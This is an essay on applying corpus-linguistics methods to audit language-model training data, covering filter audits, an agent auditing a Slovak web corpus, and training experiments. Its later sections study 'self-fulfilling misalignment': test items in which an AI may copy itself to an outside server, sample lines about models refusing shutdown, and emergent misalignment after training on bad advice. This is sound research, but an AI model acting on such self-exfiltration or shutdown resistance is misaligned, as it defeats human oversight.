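A G² of 130 is strong evidence of a difference but doesn't measure its size, as *Log Ratio*, an introduction from CASS, a research centre at Lancaster University, explains. "Refuses" occurs 120 times per million words in the target corpus and 30 times per million in the reference corpus, so it is four times as common in the target corpus. The Log Ratio is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, which is 2 here, and each additional point means another doubling.

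Analysts report the two figures together because G² grows with the amount of text. With ten times as much of the same kinds of text, G² would be about 1,300, but the word would still be four times as common. In corpora as large as those used for training, almost every difference becomes significant. If a word occurs 30.6 times per million in one corpus of 10 billion words and 30 times per million in another, G² is about 59, though the difference is only 2%. The manual for WordSmith, a popular program for this work, offers a score that adjusts for corpus size, but by that score this trivial difference would still count as "very strong" evidence.

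Effect sizes such as the Log Ratio have the opposite fault. A misspelling that occurs three times in the target corpus and never in the reference corpus has an infinite ratio. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert recommends calculating a range for the Log Ratio, widening it to allow for the number of words tested, and reporting the end nearer to zero, or zero if the range includes it. With 100,000 candidate words, this lowers the score for "refuses" from 2 to about 1.2, which means the word is a little more than twice as frequent in the target corpus as in the reference corpus.

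The keywords depend on the reference corpus. Comparing pages about AI shutdowns with general web text would give unsurprising top keywords, such as "AI" and "robot". Pages about the shutdown of factories and power stations would be a more useful reference corpus, because the keywords would then show what writers say about an AI that they don't say about other machines.

Engineers list the most common words and phrases in a corpus, but Elazar and colleagues found that these were often rows of punctuation marks and repeated boilerplate. Unlike a frequency list, a classifier compares kinds of text, and engineers can extract the words that influence it most. When Henriksson and colleagues did this for English discussion pages, the words included "thread" and "topic", but also "cycling". A keyword list is easier to check than a classifier's list because anyone can recount the words.

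### Dispersion and collocation

A text that uses a word once tends to use it again, so words aren't distributed independently across a corpus. Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, looked for words typical of academic writing in the Brown corpus, a million-word collection from the 1960s. The 50 words with the highest G² included "staining" (37 occurrences) and "bronchial" (29), but each appeared in only one text. Similarly, one long novel in the shutdown pages could make its hero's surname look like typical vocabulary for AI.

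Dispersion measures how evenly a word is spread over the parts of a corpus. As Rayson and Potts explain, it helps show how widely texts or genres share a word. Gries uses a quantity from information theory called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log₂(p/q)

For each part of the corpus, p is its share of the word's occurrences and q is its share of the whole text. If a corpus has four equal parts, D is 0 when a word is equally common in all of them and log₂(1/0.25), or 2, when every occurrence is in one part. A simpler method is to count the documents that contain a word rather than the word's occurrences. Evert cites two studies that found this more robust.

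Gries proposes reporting frequency, association with the target corpus and dispersion separately. In the academic texts, association alone brought up rare terms such as "brucellosis", while dispersion brought up "results", "method" and "however". The dispersion list is clearly better for students of academic English. The choice is less obvious for an alignment team, since a single text could matter if the corpus repeats it many times. Deduplication deals with most repeated texts, but it doesn't remove a long novel that mentions a surname 400 times.

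Collocation is the tendency of words to occur near each other. *TACOMORE* (2024), which tests language models on tasks from corpus linguistics, describes the standard procedure, which is to look at the three or five words on either side of a chosen word. The Log Ratio also works here. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "shut down" occurs 10,000 times in the million words about AI. Five words on either side make 100,000 words of surrounding text. If 40 of the 120 cases of "refuses" fall within that text, "refuses" is 4.5 times as common near "shut down" as elsewhere. Elazar and colleagues measure a related property, the sentiment of text that mentions demographic groups. Collocation is more specific because it shows which words are responsible, although in this example it doesn't show who refuses.

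### Reading concordance lines

To find out who refuses, somebody has to read. A concordance lists every occurrence of a phrase with the text around it. These invented lines show what a researcher might find for "refuses to shut down":

| Line | What the rest of the page shows |
|---|---|
| "the ship's computer refuses to shut down and seals the airlock" | A film summary, in which an AI resists |
| "my laptop refuses to shut down since the update" | A help forum, with no AI involved |
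| "the firm refuses to shut down its chatbot despite complaints" | A news report, in which people refuse |
| "great, my vacuum cleaner refuses to shut down, so the uprising has begun" | A joke about a broken switch |
| "the claim that the model refuses to shut down misreads the experiment" | A writer who quotes the claim to reject it |
| "the model refuses to shut down in 7 of 100 runs" | A research report, in which an AI resists |

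A program that counts the phrase finds six cases of resistance, but a careful reader finds two, one of them fictional. The joke is harder to classify because nothing in it resists, yet it is funny only to people who know stories about rebellious machines, which is evidence that such stories are common knowledge. The firm and its chatbot illustrate a different problem. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that debates about AI risk can mistake people's choices for the autonomy of machines.

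Grammar can help a program interpret some of these lines. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) studied thousands of news articles, too many to annotate by hand, using a program that marks semantic frames. These are types of situation with fixed roles, such as a danger and whoever it threatens. The frames made it possible to collect the sentences in which AI was the source of danger. A program like this should be able to tell the firm from the chatbot, because the two have different roles in the sentence. It is less likely to catch the joke, because the sentence has the same grammar whether or not the writer means it.

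Whether any of this affects a model depends on whether the model has learned from context, as with "nappies", that machines behave differently in jokes and in reports. Close reading can't settle that, but it can keep a researcher from attributing a model's behaviour to six examples of resistance when the corpus contains only two.

### Checking that readers agree

Readers need categories before they can count anything. The test questions in *Alignment Pretraining* offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, but a machine in a real text may comply sadly, argue and then comply, or never learn that somebody plans to switch it off. The researcher defines each category with examples, and two people independently apply the definitions to the same documents.

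If they agree on 90% of the documents, that sounds good, but it can mean little when the trait is rare. Suppose that each reader marks 10% of 400 documents as portraying resistance. If both marked at random, they would both say yes 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), and so agree on 82% of the documents by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

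κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Each reader marked 40 documents, so both would report that 10% of the documents portray resistance, but they marked only 20 of the same documents. If the trait were in half the documents, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

When kappa is low, the readers usually go back to their definitions. They may find that one of them counted jokes and the other did not, and that a new rule removes most of the disagreement. Expertise and care also affect agreement. Henriksson and colleagues report that trained experts agreed on 78% to 84% of the French, Finnish and Swedish pages they both labelled. For a Slovenian collection, experts who double-checked their work reached 0.71 on a measure similar to kappa.

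Machine learning teams already know agreement statistics such as kappa well, and often calculate them for labels they buy from contractors. Corpus expertise helps more with choosing the readers and categories. If two readers both miss a joke, they still agree, so the mistake doesn't lower their kappa. Researchers increasingly give this kind of reading to language models, and two models can also make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from similar text. A useful check is to have someone who knows the source well, such as a forum regular, read a few dozen of the same documents.

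### Describing sources and gaps

An archivist would next ask where the marked documents came from. In the invented sample, four of the 200 news and reference pages portrayed an AI that resists. If all four retell one press release about an experiment, the 1.4 points they add to the total depend on a single event. Removing near-duplicates would not have caught this if four journalists had rewritten the release in their own words. A provenance record like the one for the factory article would show the shared source, and compiling such records for 60 marked documents would take perhaps a few days.

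The archivist would also survey what is missing. Engineers record how many pages each filter removes, and the researcher can also run the shutdown search on the discarded pages and calculate their keywords against the pages that remain. A word list like C4's may have removed many stories written for adults and kept the ones for children, in which robots are perhaps friendlier. Desai and colleagues note that common quality filters tend to reject writing from poorer, less educated and rural areas. Pages that no crawler copied are harder to examine, but the researcher can take an outside list, such as 100 well-known stories in which somebody switches off a machine, and check how many the corpus contains or discusses.

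There are two standard forms for documenting a dataset. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement for language datasets, which records why the makers chose the texts, which varieties of language they contain, who wrote and labelled them, and in what situation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, which works for any kind of data and records why its makers created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what uses suit it, and who maintains it.

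Documentation of training corpora varies widely. Desai and colleagues compared the documentation of four corpora with archivists' finding aids, the guides that help visitors use a collection. OpenAI listed the most common web domains in WebText but published no full description of the corpus. The Pile's documentation describes its component collections in some detail. ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages built by a workshop of more than 1,000 researchers, came with a tool that let outsiders search it.

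Engineers' own descriptions already cover much of what belongs in a datasheet. They tend to omit the information about writers and situations that belongs in a data statement, partly because it is hard to provide for a web corpus. The makers of such a corpus could say little more about who wrote the texts than "people who publish online". A description of one stratum can be much more specific. For the fiction in the shutdown sample, it could list the sites that supplied most of the stories, the years they cover, the content that the sites' rules forbid, and how many of the stories retell the same few films.

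## What audits of training corpora have found

A datasheet can only include what the makers of a corpus know about it, and they often know little about the individual pages. Auditors examine the finished corpus itself. Audits since 2021 have found text that the makers had kept or discarded without knowing it. Computational linguists carried out most of these audits, sometimes using questions from sociolinguistics.

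### What filters throw away

C4's makers filtered it with a list of forbidden words that was first used to keep a search engine from suggesting obscene words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the corpus with and without the list. They found that the list cut C4 from 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens to 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. That is 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average about three times as long as the ones that stayed, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a forbidden word.

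Most of the analysis was automated. One program sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual, and others were about science, medicine, law or politics. A second program, trained on 60 million tweets and census data, estimated which dialect of English each page used. The list removed 42% of the pages the program classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The researchers themselves read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual.

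The list includes a slur that many African Americans have reclaimed, so a sociolinguist could have predicted some of this from the list alone. But the list is not the main reason that C4 contains so little African American English. The dialect program found it in only 0.07% of C4's documents, and the same figures imply a share of about 0.11% before the list was applied. Either people seldom write whole web pages in the dialect, or the program, which was trained on tweets, often misses it there.

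It is harder to guess what a quality filter will remove. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 compared each page with books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. They wanted to find the filter's "language ideology", a sociolinguistic term for unspoken beliefs about whose language is better. Articles scored higher if the school was large, urban, or in an area with expensive homes and many adults with degrees.

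Each of these effects was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in a school's average score, and all the characteristics of schools and neighbourhoods together explained about 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more, with an opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than one about food. The main comparison of schools didn't control for topic, so part of the difference may come from what students in richer areas write about rather than how they write.

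The filter's scores also matched ordinary judgments of quality poorly. It scored articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets about the same, and it scored fan fiction higher than poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes. For essays from an English exam, the scores varied greatly with the essay question but little with the examiners' marks.

Developers have since changed their filters. Olmo 3's filter was trained on chatbot conversations and simple explanations, and many other filters now score pages for educational value. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that the educational score favours education, history and science over entertainment, business and travel. The figures for GPT-3 don't apply to these newer filters, which also favour some kinds of pages over others and need to be measured separately.

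### What filters leave in

Developers find it hardest to notice bad text in languages they don't speak. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who work on language technology and together knew about 70 languages. The volunteers examined 205 corpora, each one language's share of a large public collection. They read up to 100 lines of each corpus and marked each line as correct, in the wrong language or not language at all. In corpora that pair sentences with translations, they also marked wrong translations.

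Fifteen of the 205 corpora contained no correct lines in the sample, and in 87, fewer than half the lines were correct. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian in mC4, a multilingual relative of C4, was Twi, a language of Ghana. In one collection of translations, a program had wrongly paired an English sentence that named Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK with a Dutch sentence that named Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands, because the two sentences have the same form.

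These problems had gone largely unreported because they hardly affect a collection's overall figures. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct if every language counts equally, but 93% if every sentence does, because most of the text is in a few big languages, where it is nearly perfect. Developers had also tested their collections mainly on the big languages.

Kreutzer and colleagues also measured how much the readers' knowledge of a language mattered. They compared labels from proficient speakers with labels from volunteers who didn't speak the language but used dictionaries and web searches. In CCAligned, a large collection of translations, the two groups agreed on 79% of lines when they judged only whether a line was correct, and on 66% when they chose among six categories. In OSCAR, a collection without translations, they agreed on 98% even with six categories. People who don't speak a language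 can usually tell that a corpus is unusable, but they are less reliable at describing what is wrong with it.

Other problems are easier to find by counting than by reading. Elazar and colleagues found that exact duplicates made up about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the training data of Meta's first Llama, and more than 60% of those in The Pile, though its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. The most common duplicate in OSCAR, with 1.8 million copies, was a notice that visitors must register before they log in. A person reading a random sample would probably not have noticed that nearly 1% of The Pile's documents were exactly 8,194 characters long. Somebody had cut a set of mathematics problems to that length.

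The same audit searched for personal information by looking for text resembling phone numbers, email addresses and IP addresses. It estimated that the English part of mC4 contains 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The researchers checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In that corpus, 92% of the email matches were real addresses, but only 66% of the phone matches were real numbers. In LAION-2B-en, a corpus of image captions, 7% of the phone matches were real.

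Toxic language was harder still to define. A classifier found it in 1% to 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, while a taxonomy-based method found it in 0.01% to 16.6%. For at least one corpus, the two methods must have differed by a factor of roughly 100.

The Allen Institute for AI used this audit's early findings while building the first version of Dolma, a predecessor of Olmo 3's corpus, and found errors in how it had removed duplicates.

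### Which places and customs a corpus covers

Corpora are usually sorted by language, which is little help in telling whether an Arabic page is about life in Egypt or Morocco. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) added labels for region and culture to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora with 30.9 billion documents in total. A program guessed the region from the web address alone, and could do so for 26% of the documents. Addresses are weak evidence, since an Egyptian recipe site may use a ".com" address and a French server. In a sample of pages that specify their own region, the program's most confident labels matched that region 41% of the time, and its low-confidence labels about 10%.

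For culture, the researchers used 14 categories, such as knowledge, artefacts and several kinds of values. Programs grouped the pages from each combination of language and region into topics, then assigned each topic to a category. Two people independently categorised 100 topics, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.25). They eventually agreed on a category for 85 of the topics. The automatic labels matched those categories for 19% of the 85 topics, or 22% after a language model revised the labels. The researchers therefore call their cultural results exploratory.

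They also labelled 277 benchmarks (standard tests) of cultural knowledge and behaviour, this time by hand, and compared the coverage of text and benchmarks across 14 categories and 19 world regions. Each of the 266 combinations of category and region had at least 50 documents, but 56 combinations (21%) had no benchmark. The Caribbean had none for 11 of the 14 categories. This suggests that benchmarks are scarcer than text, though 50 documents out of 30.9 billion is a very low threshold, and many of the category labels are probably wrong.

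An earlier version of the analysis also found hardly any text about the Caribbean, but it used a subset of FineWeb with only about a fiftieth of the English pages. The gap disappeared when the researchers analysed the full corpus.

Comparisons within a language are more reliable because they depend less on any single label being right. The mix of topics on Arabic-language pages from Egypt and Morocco differed about 40 times as much as expected from chance differences between samples. English-language pages from India and the United States differed nearly as much. Such differences stayed above the chance level when the team scrambled the category labels to imitate the errors it had measured. This supports the sociolinguists' view that "Arabic" and "English" are too broad to describe a corpus. Some of the differences may still come from a handful of websites, since about a third of the language-region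 combinations drew more than half their documents from a single site.

### An agent reads the Slovak web

Language models can now read many languages well, so an alignment team might reasonably have them audit a corpus instead of hiring people. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) tried this in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, using the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb-2. FineWeb-2's makers applied a single set of procedures to more than a thousand languages, and they ask users to check the results for the languages they care about.

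The auditor was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, run as an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps. It had eleven tools. Five let it read documents, up to a total of 300. With these it could draw a sample, open one document, search the text, check the language line by line, and read examples of what a rule selects. The other six did not count towards this limit. They described the data, counted and grouped documents, listed the most common websites, tracked a type of page from one crawl to the next, measured how much of the corpus a rule selects, and saved findings.

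The instructions asked the agent to find systematic defects but didn't name any. For each finding, the agent had to write a rule that picks out the affected pages, such as "every page on these two hosting services". A program can then apply the rule to the next crawl without a model. Running all the rules on the whole corpus took less than a second. The researchers estimate that having the same model classify every page would cost $12,000 to $90,000.

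In three runs, which cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each, the agent made seven distinct findings about four phenomena. One native Slovak speaker then labelled a sample of pages for each finding, mixed with random pages from the corpus. The speaker did not see the pages' web addresses or know why each had been chosen, and counted a page as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was unusable as text.

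| Phenomenon | Finding | Share of corpus | Pages labelled | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content farm | Nonsense pages on free hosting | 5.32% | 19 | 74% |
| Adult spam | Word salad | 0.39% | 19 | 84% |
| Adult spam | Stuffed keywords | 0.36% | 12 | 83% |
| Adult spam | Networks of fake sites | 0.20% | 20 | 100% |
| Czech in a Slovak corpus | Mixed Czech and Slovak | 0.17% | 21 | 81% |
| Czech in a Slovak corpus | Czech labelled as Slovak | 0.12% | 17 | 53% |
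| Translation farm | Machine-translated health articles | 0.28% | 14 | 7% |
| None | Random pages for comparison | | 25 | 8% |

The content farm consisted of 1.4 million pages on Google's free Firebase hosting service. Many of the sites had names like "how to get rich" in Slovak, and a program had stitched their text together from unrelated fragments. The pages were long, so they supplied 12.3% of the words in the corpus. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of one crawl in early 2023. It got past the filters because the language classifier gave the pages an average 98% probability of being Slovak, and because no two pages were similar enough to count as duplicates.

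The researchers also gave the same model, without tools, four fixed samples of 300 documents each. It received the first 400 characters of each document and details such as its web address, and proposed rules in the same way. One sample was random. The other three contained the pages with the lowest language confidence, pages on which language classifiers disagreed, and pages with the most near-duplicates. The low-confidence sample led to four rules that the native speaker's labels supported, at a cost of $1.03, while each run of the agent produced two or three such rules. The random sample also revealed the content farm, since about 16 of any 300 random pages belong to it.

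In this experiment, exploring freely worked no better than reading a well-chosen sample, which is roughly what a corpus linguist would have advised. But the agent also measured how common each defect was and explained how it had escaped the filters. These results come from a few runs on one language, and stronger models may do better. In a separate run with the same limit, Claude Opus 5 made eight findings, including four possible new problems that nobody has yet checked. A model did the reading for a few dollars, so the labour of reading is no longer a good reason to hire people.

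### Labels for three billion documents

Models can also label every page in a corpus. Idahl and colleagues trained three small models to give each document 18 labels, for properties such as its type, intended audience, how much reasoning it contains and how strongly commercial interests influence it. The models handle 57 languages. The largest model labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on nearly 4,000 graphics processors. The team has published labels for more than three billion documents.

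The labels capture differences that a single quality score would miss. For example, the largest model rated 21.4% of German text from PDFs as excellent, but only 2.4% of German text in FineWeb-2. It also detected heavy marketing in the top quality tier of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus.

Idahl and colleagues tested the labels only against those of another model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 3,000 documents. Their largest model scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Large models had supplied nearly all the labels that the small ones learned from, so all of them may misread the same pages. A comparison with human readers can reveal problems with labels, as it did for FineWeb-CLaR's cultural labels, which came from a different method.

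### What people still supplied

In both projects, people defined what to look for. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on an 8,000-word manual that defines each label. They kept only properties that would be useful for filtering, and none of the 18 properties records who wrote a document or where else it appeared. Šuppa and colleagues gave their agent no list of defects, but told it that a defect was text that is wrong, misleading or unusable in a corpus presented as Slovak. A fluent article that repeats a government's talking points would probably not count as a defect under that definition. An agent could look for such articles if asked, but the person asking would first need to know that they might matter.

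Šuppa and colleagues also had to change a definition halfway through. After the native speaker had labelled 235 pages, the team clarified that a fluent, correctly spelled page still counts as junk if it exists only to hold links or keywords. Applying that definition requires judging a page's purpose as well as its language.

People also checked the findings, which changed the results. The native speaker's labels didn't support the finding about machine-translated health articles, which looked no worse than random pages. But the agent and the speaker had seen different things. The agent had seen the web addresses and worked out from them that hundreds of unrelated sites carried the same collection of articles, apparently translated from Russian. The speaker saw single pages without addresses, under guidelines that accept a decent translation, so the human check didn't consider where the articles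 came from. The articles are mostly fine as samples of readable Slovak, but as medical information they are one source that appears to be hundreds, much like the press release about the factory.

People are no longer the only source of knowledge about a corpus's language. In a trial run, the agent noticed unprompted that language classifiers mislabel informal Slovak written without accents as Czech, and it lowered its estimate of how many of those pages were defective. Idahl and colleagues have their models write a one-sentence summary of each document so that English speakers can look through text they can't read. Native speakers still matter as a check, particularly in languages that models handle less well, but a team could get that help from a few people for a few days.

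The objection is therefore right about reading and largely right about languages, but weaker on the choice of what to look for. Engineers chose well when they looked for duplicates, phone numbers and spam, problems they already understood. Dodge and colleagues also counted text from government websites in C4, including 34 million tokens from US military sites, but such a count misses official text that other sites repost. None of these audits examined how a corpus portrays AI systems.

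### From the corpus to the model

Finding something in a corpus doesn't establish that a model learned it. Dodge and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, which was built from a model trained on C4, with questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. The model tended to associate Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The model's bias matches this difference, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that one caused the other. UnifiedQA had also had further training on other data.

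Kreutzer and colleagues compared their quality scores with the performance of a translation model trained on similar data. Across 21 languages, the model translated better where the text was cleaner (a correlation of 0.44), but its performance correlated more strongly with the amount of text (0.66). This is only suggestive, because the languages differ in many other ways. Šuppa and colleagues did not measure how the content farm affects a model, and Idahl and colleagues had not yet tested whether filtering by their labels improves one. Nonsense that makes up an eighth of the words in a corpus could damage a model's Slovak, or the model could learn to produce it only when a prompt looks like spam.

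These auditors all worked on public corpora or on reconstructions of private ones. Elazar and colleagues complained that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, both released in 2023, had revealed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Leading developers probably start from much of the same web, so the Slovak content farm may well have been in their crawls. Outsiders can't tell whether the developers' filters removed it, or what licensed, private or machine-written text the developers added. The developers could run all these audits on their own data, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

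## Training experiments that change the text and measure the behaviour

To find out whether something in a corpus affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to train models that differ only in their training text. If the models are the same size, are trained on the same amount of text and get the same later training, a consistent difference in their behaviour must come from the text that changed. A version that takes less compute is to train an existing model further on the text in question, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese state media.

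The results can still be hard to interpret. Researchers who remove some text usually replace it with other text, because a model trained on less text tends to be worse for that reason alone. The experiment then compares the effects of the removed text with those of its replacement. Two training runs on identical text can also turn out differently by chance. Repeating every run would show how much the results vary, but training is expensive, so researchers often train only one model for each version of the corpus.

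Longpre and colleagues ran an early series of these experiments in 2023. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, filtering or sources, then gave every model the same further training for each test. Dropping pages with low quality scores improved most test results but also made the models produce more toxic text. Dropping toxic pages did the reverse. This is partly because highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, and books scored high on both. Someone who knew the corpora could have guessed that a quality filter would not make a model less toxic. But the researchers found that the characteristics of the text did not predict which tests a filter would help with.

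### One register at a time

If register matters as much as corpus linguists believe, models trained on different registers should differ. Myntti and colleagues tested this by training models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens from a single register or a mixture. They kept the model design and training settings the same. The scores below are averages over nine standard tests of abilities such as scientific knowledge, common sense and reasoning about social situations.

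| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same mixture without opinion | 46.6% |
| Hybrid pages that both instruct and inform | 46.5% |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
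| News reports | 41.8% |
| Song lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

News did badly, although editors check it more carefully than most web text. Opinion did surprisingly well. Adding it to a mixture of instructions and descriptions raised the score by about a point, to slightly above that of a model trained on FineWeb (46.6%). Adding forum discussions as well lowered the score to 46.4%.

The averages hide large differences between tests. The model trained on instructions was among the best at physical common sense and at completing sentences, but among the worst on general knowledge. Training on narrative helped with questions about social situations but helped little with science questions. The model trained on lyrics came last, though none of the nine tests involved writing poetry.

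These results support the corpus linguists' claim that register is a useful way to sort training text, but they are less clear about why. Registers also differ in topic, and the researchers suggest that the news model did relatively well on one knowledge test because news covers politics, business and science. Separating the effects of register and topic would require texts on the same topics in different registers. The best mixtures also score within a point or so of each other, and each score comes from a single training run.

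All nine tests measure capability. A model can correctly explain how to mend a tap and why a guest might be offended, and still deceive its users.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. Some are fiction, and others come from researchers who warn about these risks. In a 2025 essay, the researcher Alex Turner used the name "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the hypothesis that models learn from such text how an AI behaves and then behave that way themselves.

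The proposed mechanism is the same as with "nappies". If a prompt contains "You are an AI assistant" and most of the AIs in the corpus are treacherous, treachery becomes a likely continuation. *Alignment Pretraining* uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt gives it a role. If the hypothesis is right, AI safety researchers add to the problem when they publish papers online.

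Cameron Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one on the unfiltered corpus. For the second, they removed the pages that their blocklist flagged and repeated randomly chosen other pages to make up the difference. They trained the other two on the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, in which an AI faces a difficult choice. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

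The blocklist removed any page that contained certain terms, including "Skynet", "OpenAI", "LLM" and the names of AI safety organisations. It also removed any page that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from a negative list, such as "kills" or "dangerous", anywhere in the text. The negative nouns included "goals", so the list could easily have removed a report on a robot football match. The blocklist met the team's two targets: it caught all 230 examples of misalignment that the team had labelled by hand, and it flagged less than 10% of the corpus. But the researchers say that such a crude list is probably unsuitable for real products.

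For the synthetic documents, the team had several language models write almost 15 million texts averaging about 740 tokens. The texts were research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. The team instructed the models to describe what the AI did, why it did it, and how its preferences led to the decision.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test's 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one, an AI discovers a security flaw that would let it copy itself to an outside server, and it can either copy itself or report the flaw. Claude based 2,671 questions on blog posts, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents describe situations like the ones in these questions. It based the other 1,503 on a textbook, and the team wrote no documents to match them. The researchers asked every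 question in eight formats, four of which reversed the order of the answers.

They also tried adding the synthetic documents late, either only during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the share of misaligned answers. They told each base model in its prompt that it was an AI, but gave the post-trained models only instructions on how to answer.

| Training text | Article questions, base model | Textbook questions, base model | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
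|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
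| Aligned documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

### How much the base models show

The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random answers, so its score is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to misbehave. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate only to 51% and made no difference on the textbook questions. These results alone would be thin evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment.

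The late additions are much better evidence. Chance can't account for 67% or 74%, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. The aligned documents also had a large effect wherever the team added them. Some of the effect resembles studying for an exam, because the team generated the documents from the article questions. The textbook questions only partly check for this, because the same model wrote them in the same two-answer format, about the same kinds of dilemma.

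The comparison between the unfiltered and filtered models matters most for reading natural corpora, because it involves no synthetic text. Removing the flagged pages lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Something in those pages, or in the way the team replaced them, affected the answers.

It is unclear which part of the removed text caused the effect. The blocklist's most common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks", and it removed many pages about science, software, biology and the military. One flagged page reports on a public meeting about military AI and begins with a robot that searches for land mines. Another is a podcast transcript in which an advertisement for a networking course comes just before a remark about genocidal conflict between intelligent species. A corpus linguist would sort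 the flagged pages into groups, such as tutorials, company news, safety research and fiction, and put them back one group at a time. If most of the effect came from fiction, a developer could leave the tutorials in.

The team also labelled 529 natural documents about AI by hand and reports only rare instances of AIs behaving well. But most of these documents came from pages with science fiction terms and from collections of AI safety writing, where well-behaved AIs are presumably scarce. A random sample of web pages about AI would show whether they are equally rare across the web.

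### What survived post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which narrowed the gaps without closing them. Of the answers to the article questions, 13% were misaligned for the model that had learned from aligned documents throughout, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. Prompting the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered these figures to 9% and 34%. Training on the aligned documents lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

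The effect of natural text shrank more. After post-training, the filtered model was only four points better than the unfiltered one on the article questions, or up to ten points better when the prompt described the model as an AI assistant.

The most awkward result is that, after post-training, the model trained on misaligned documents throughout gave fewer misaligned answers than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. This was true for both sets of questions and all four prompts the team tried. The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Other researchers have reported something similar for toxic text.

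That explanation does not easily account for the models that saw misaligned documents only in midtraining or afterwards, which stayed about ten points worse than the unfiltered model on the article questions. Perhaps a model needs early exposure, or ten times as many documents, to benefit. The team also could not explain why the model with misaligned documents throughout became markedly less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents had not changed. Each version cost about $35,000 to train, and the team trained it only once. The published margins of error cover only the eight question formats, so they don't rule out a chance result from a single training run.

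Even so, the result suggests that a model's behaviour is hard to predict just by reading its corpus. Two models were trained on the same kind of document, and whether they ended up better or worse than normal seems to have depended on when in training the documents appeared and how often.

The team also trained the finished models further. The differences between them remained after another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, however, produced emergent misalignment in all four main models. This is when a model that has learned one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on other subjects too. For example, the model originally trained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked about ruling the world. None of the corpora gave consistent protection.

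### OpenAI's test on a larger model

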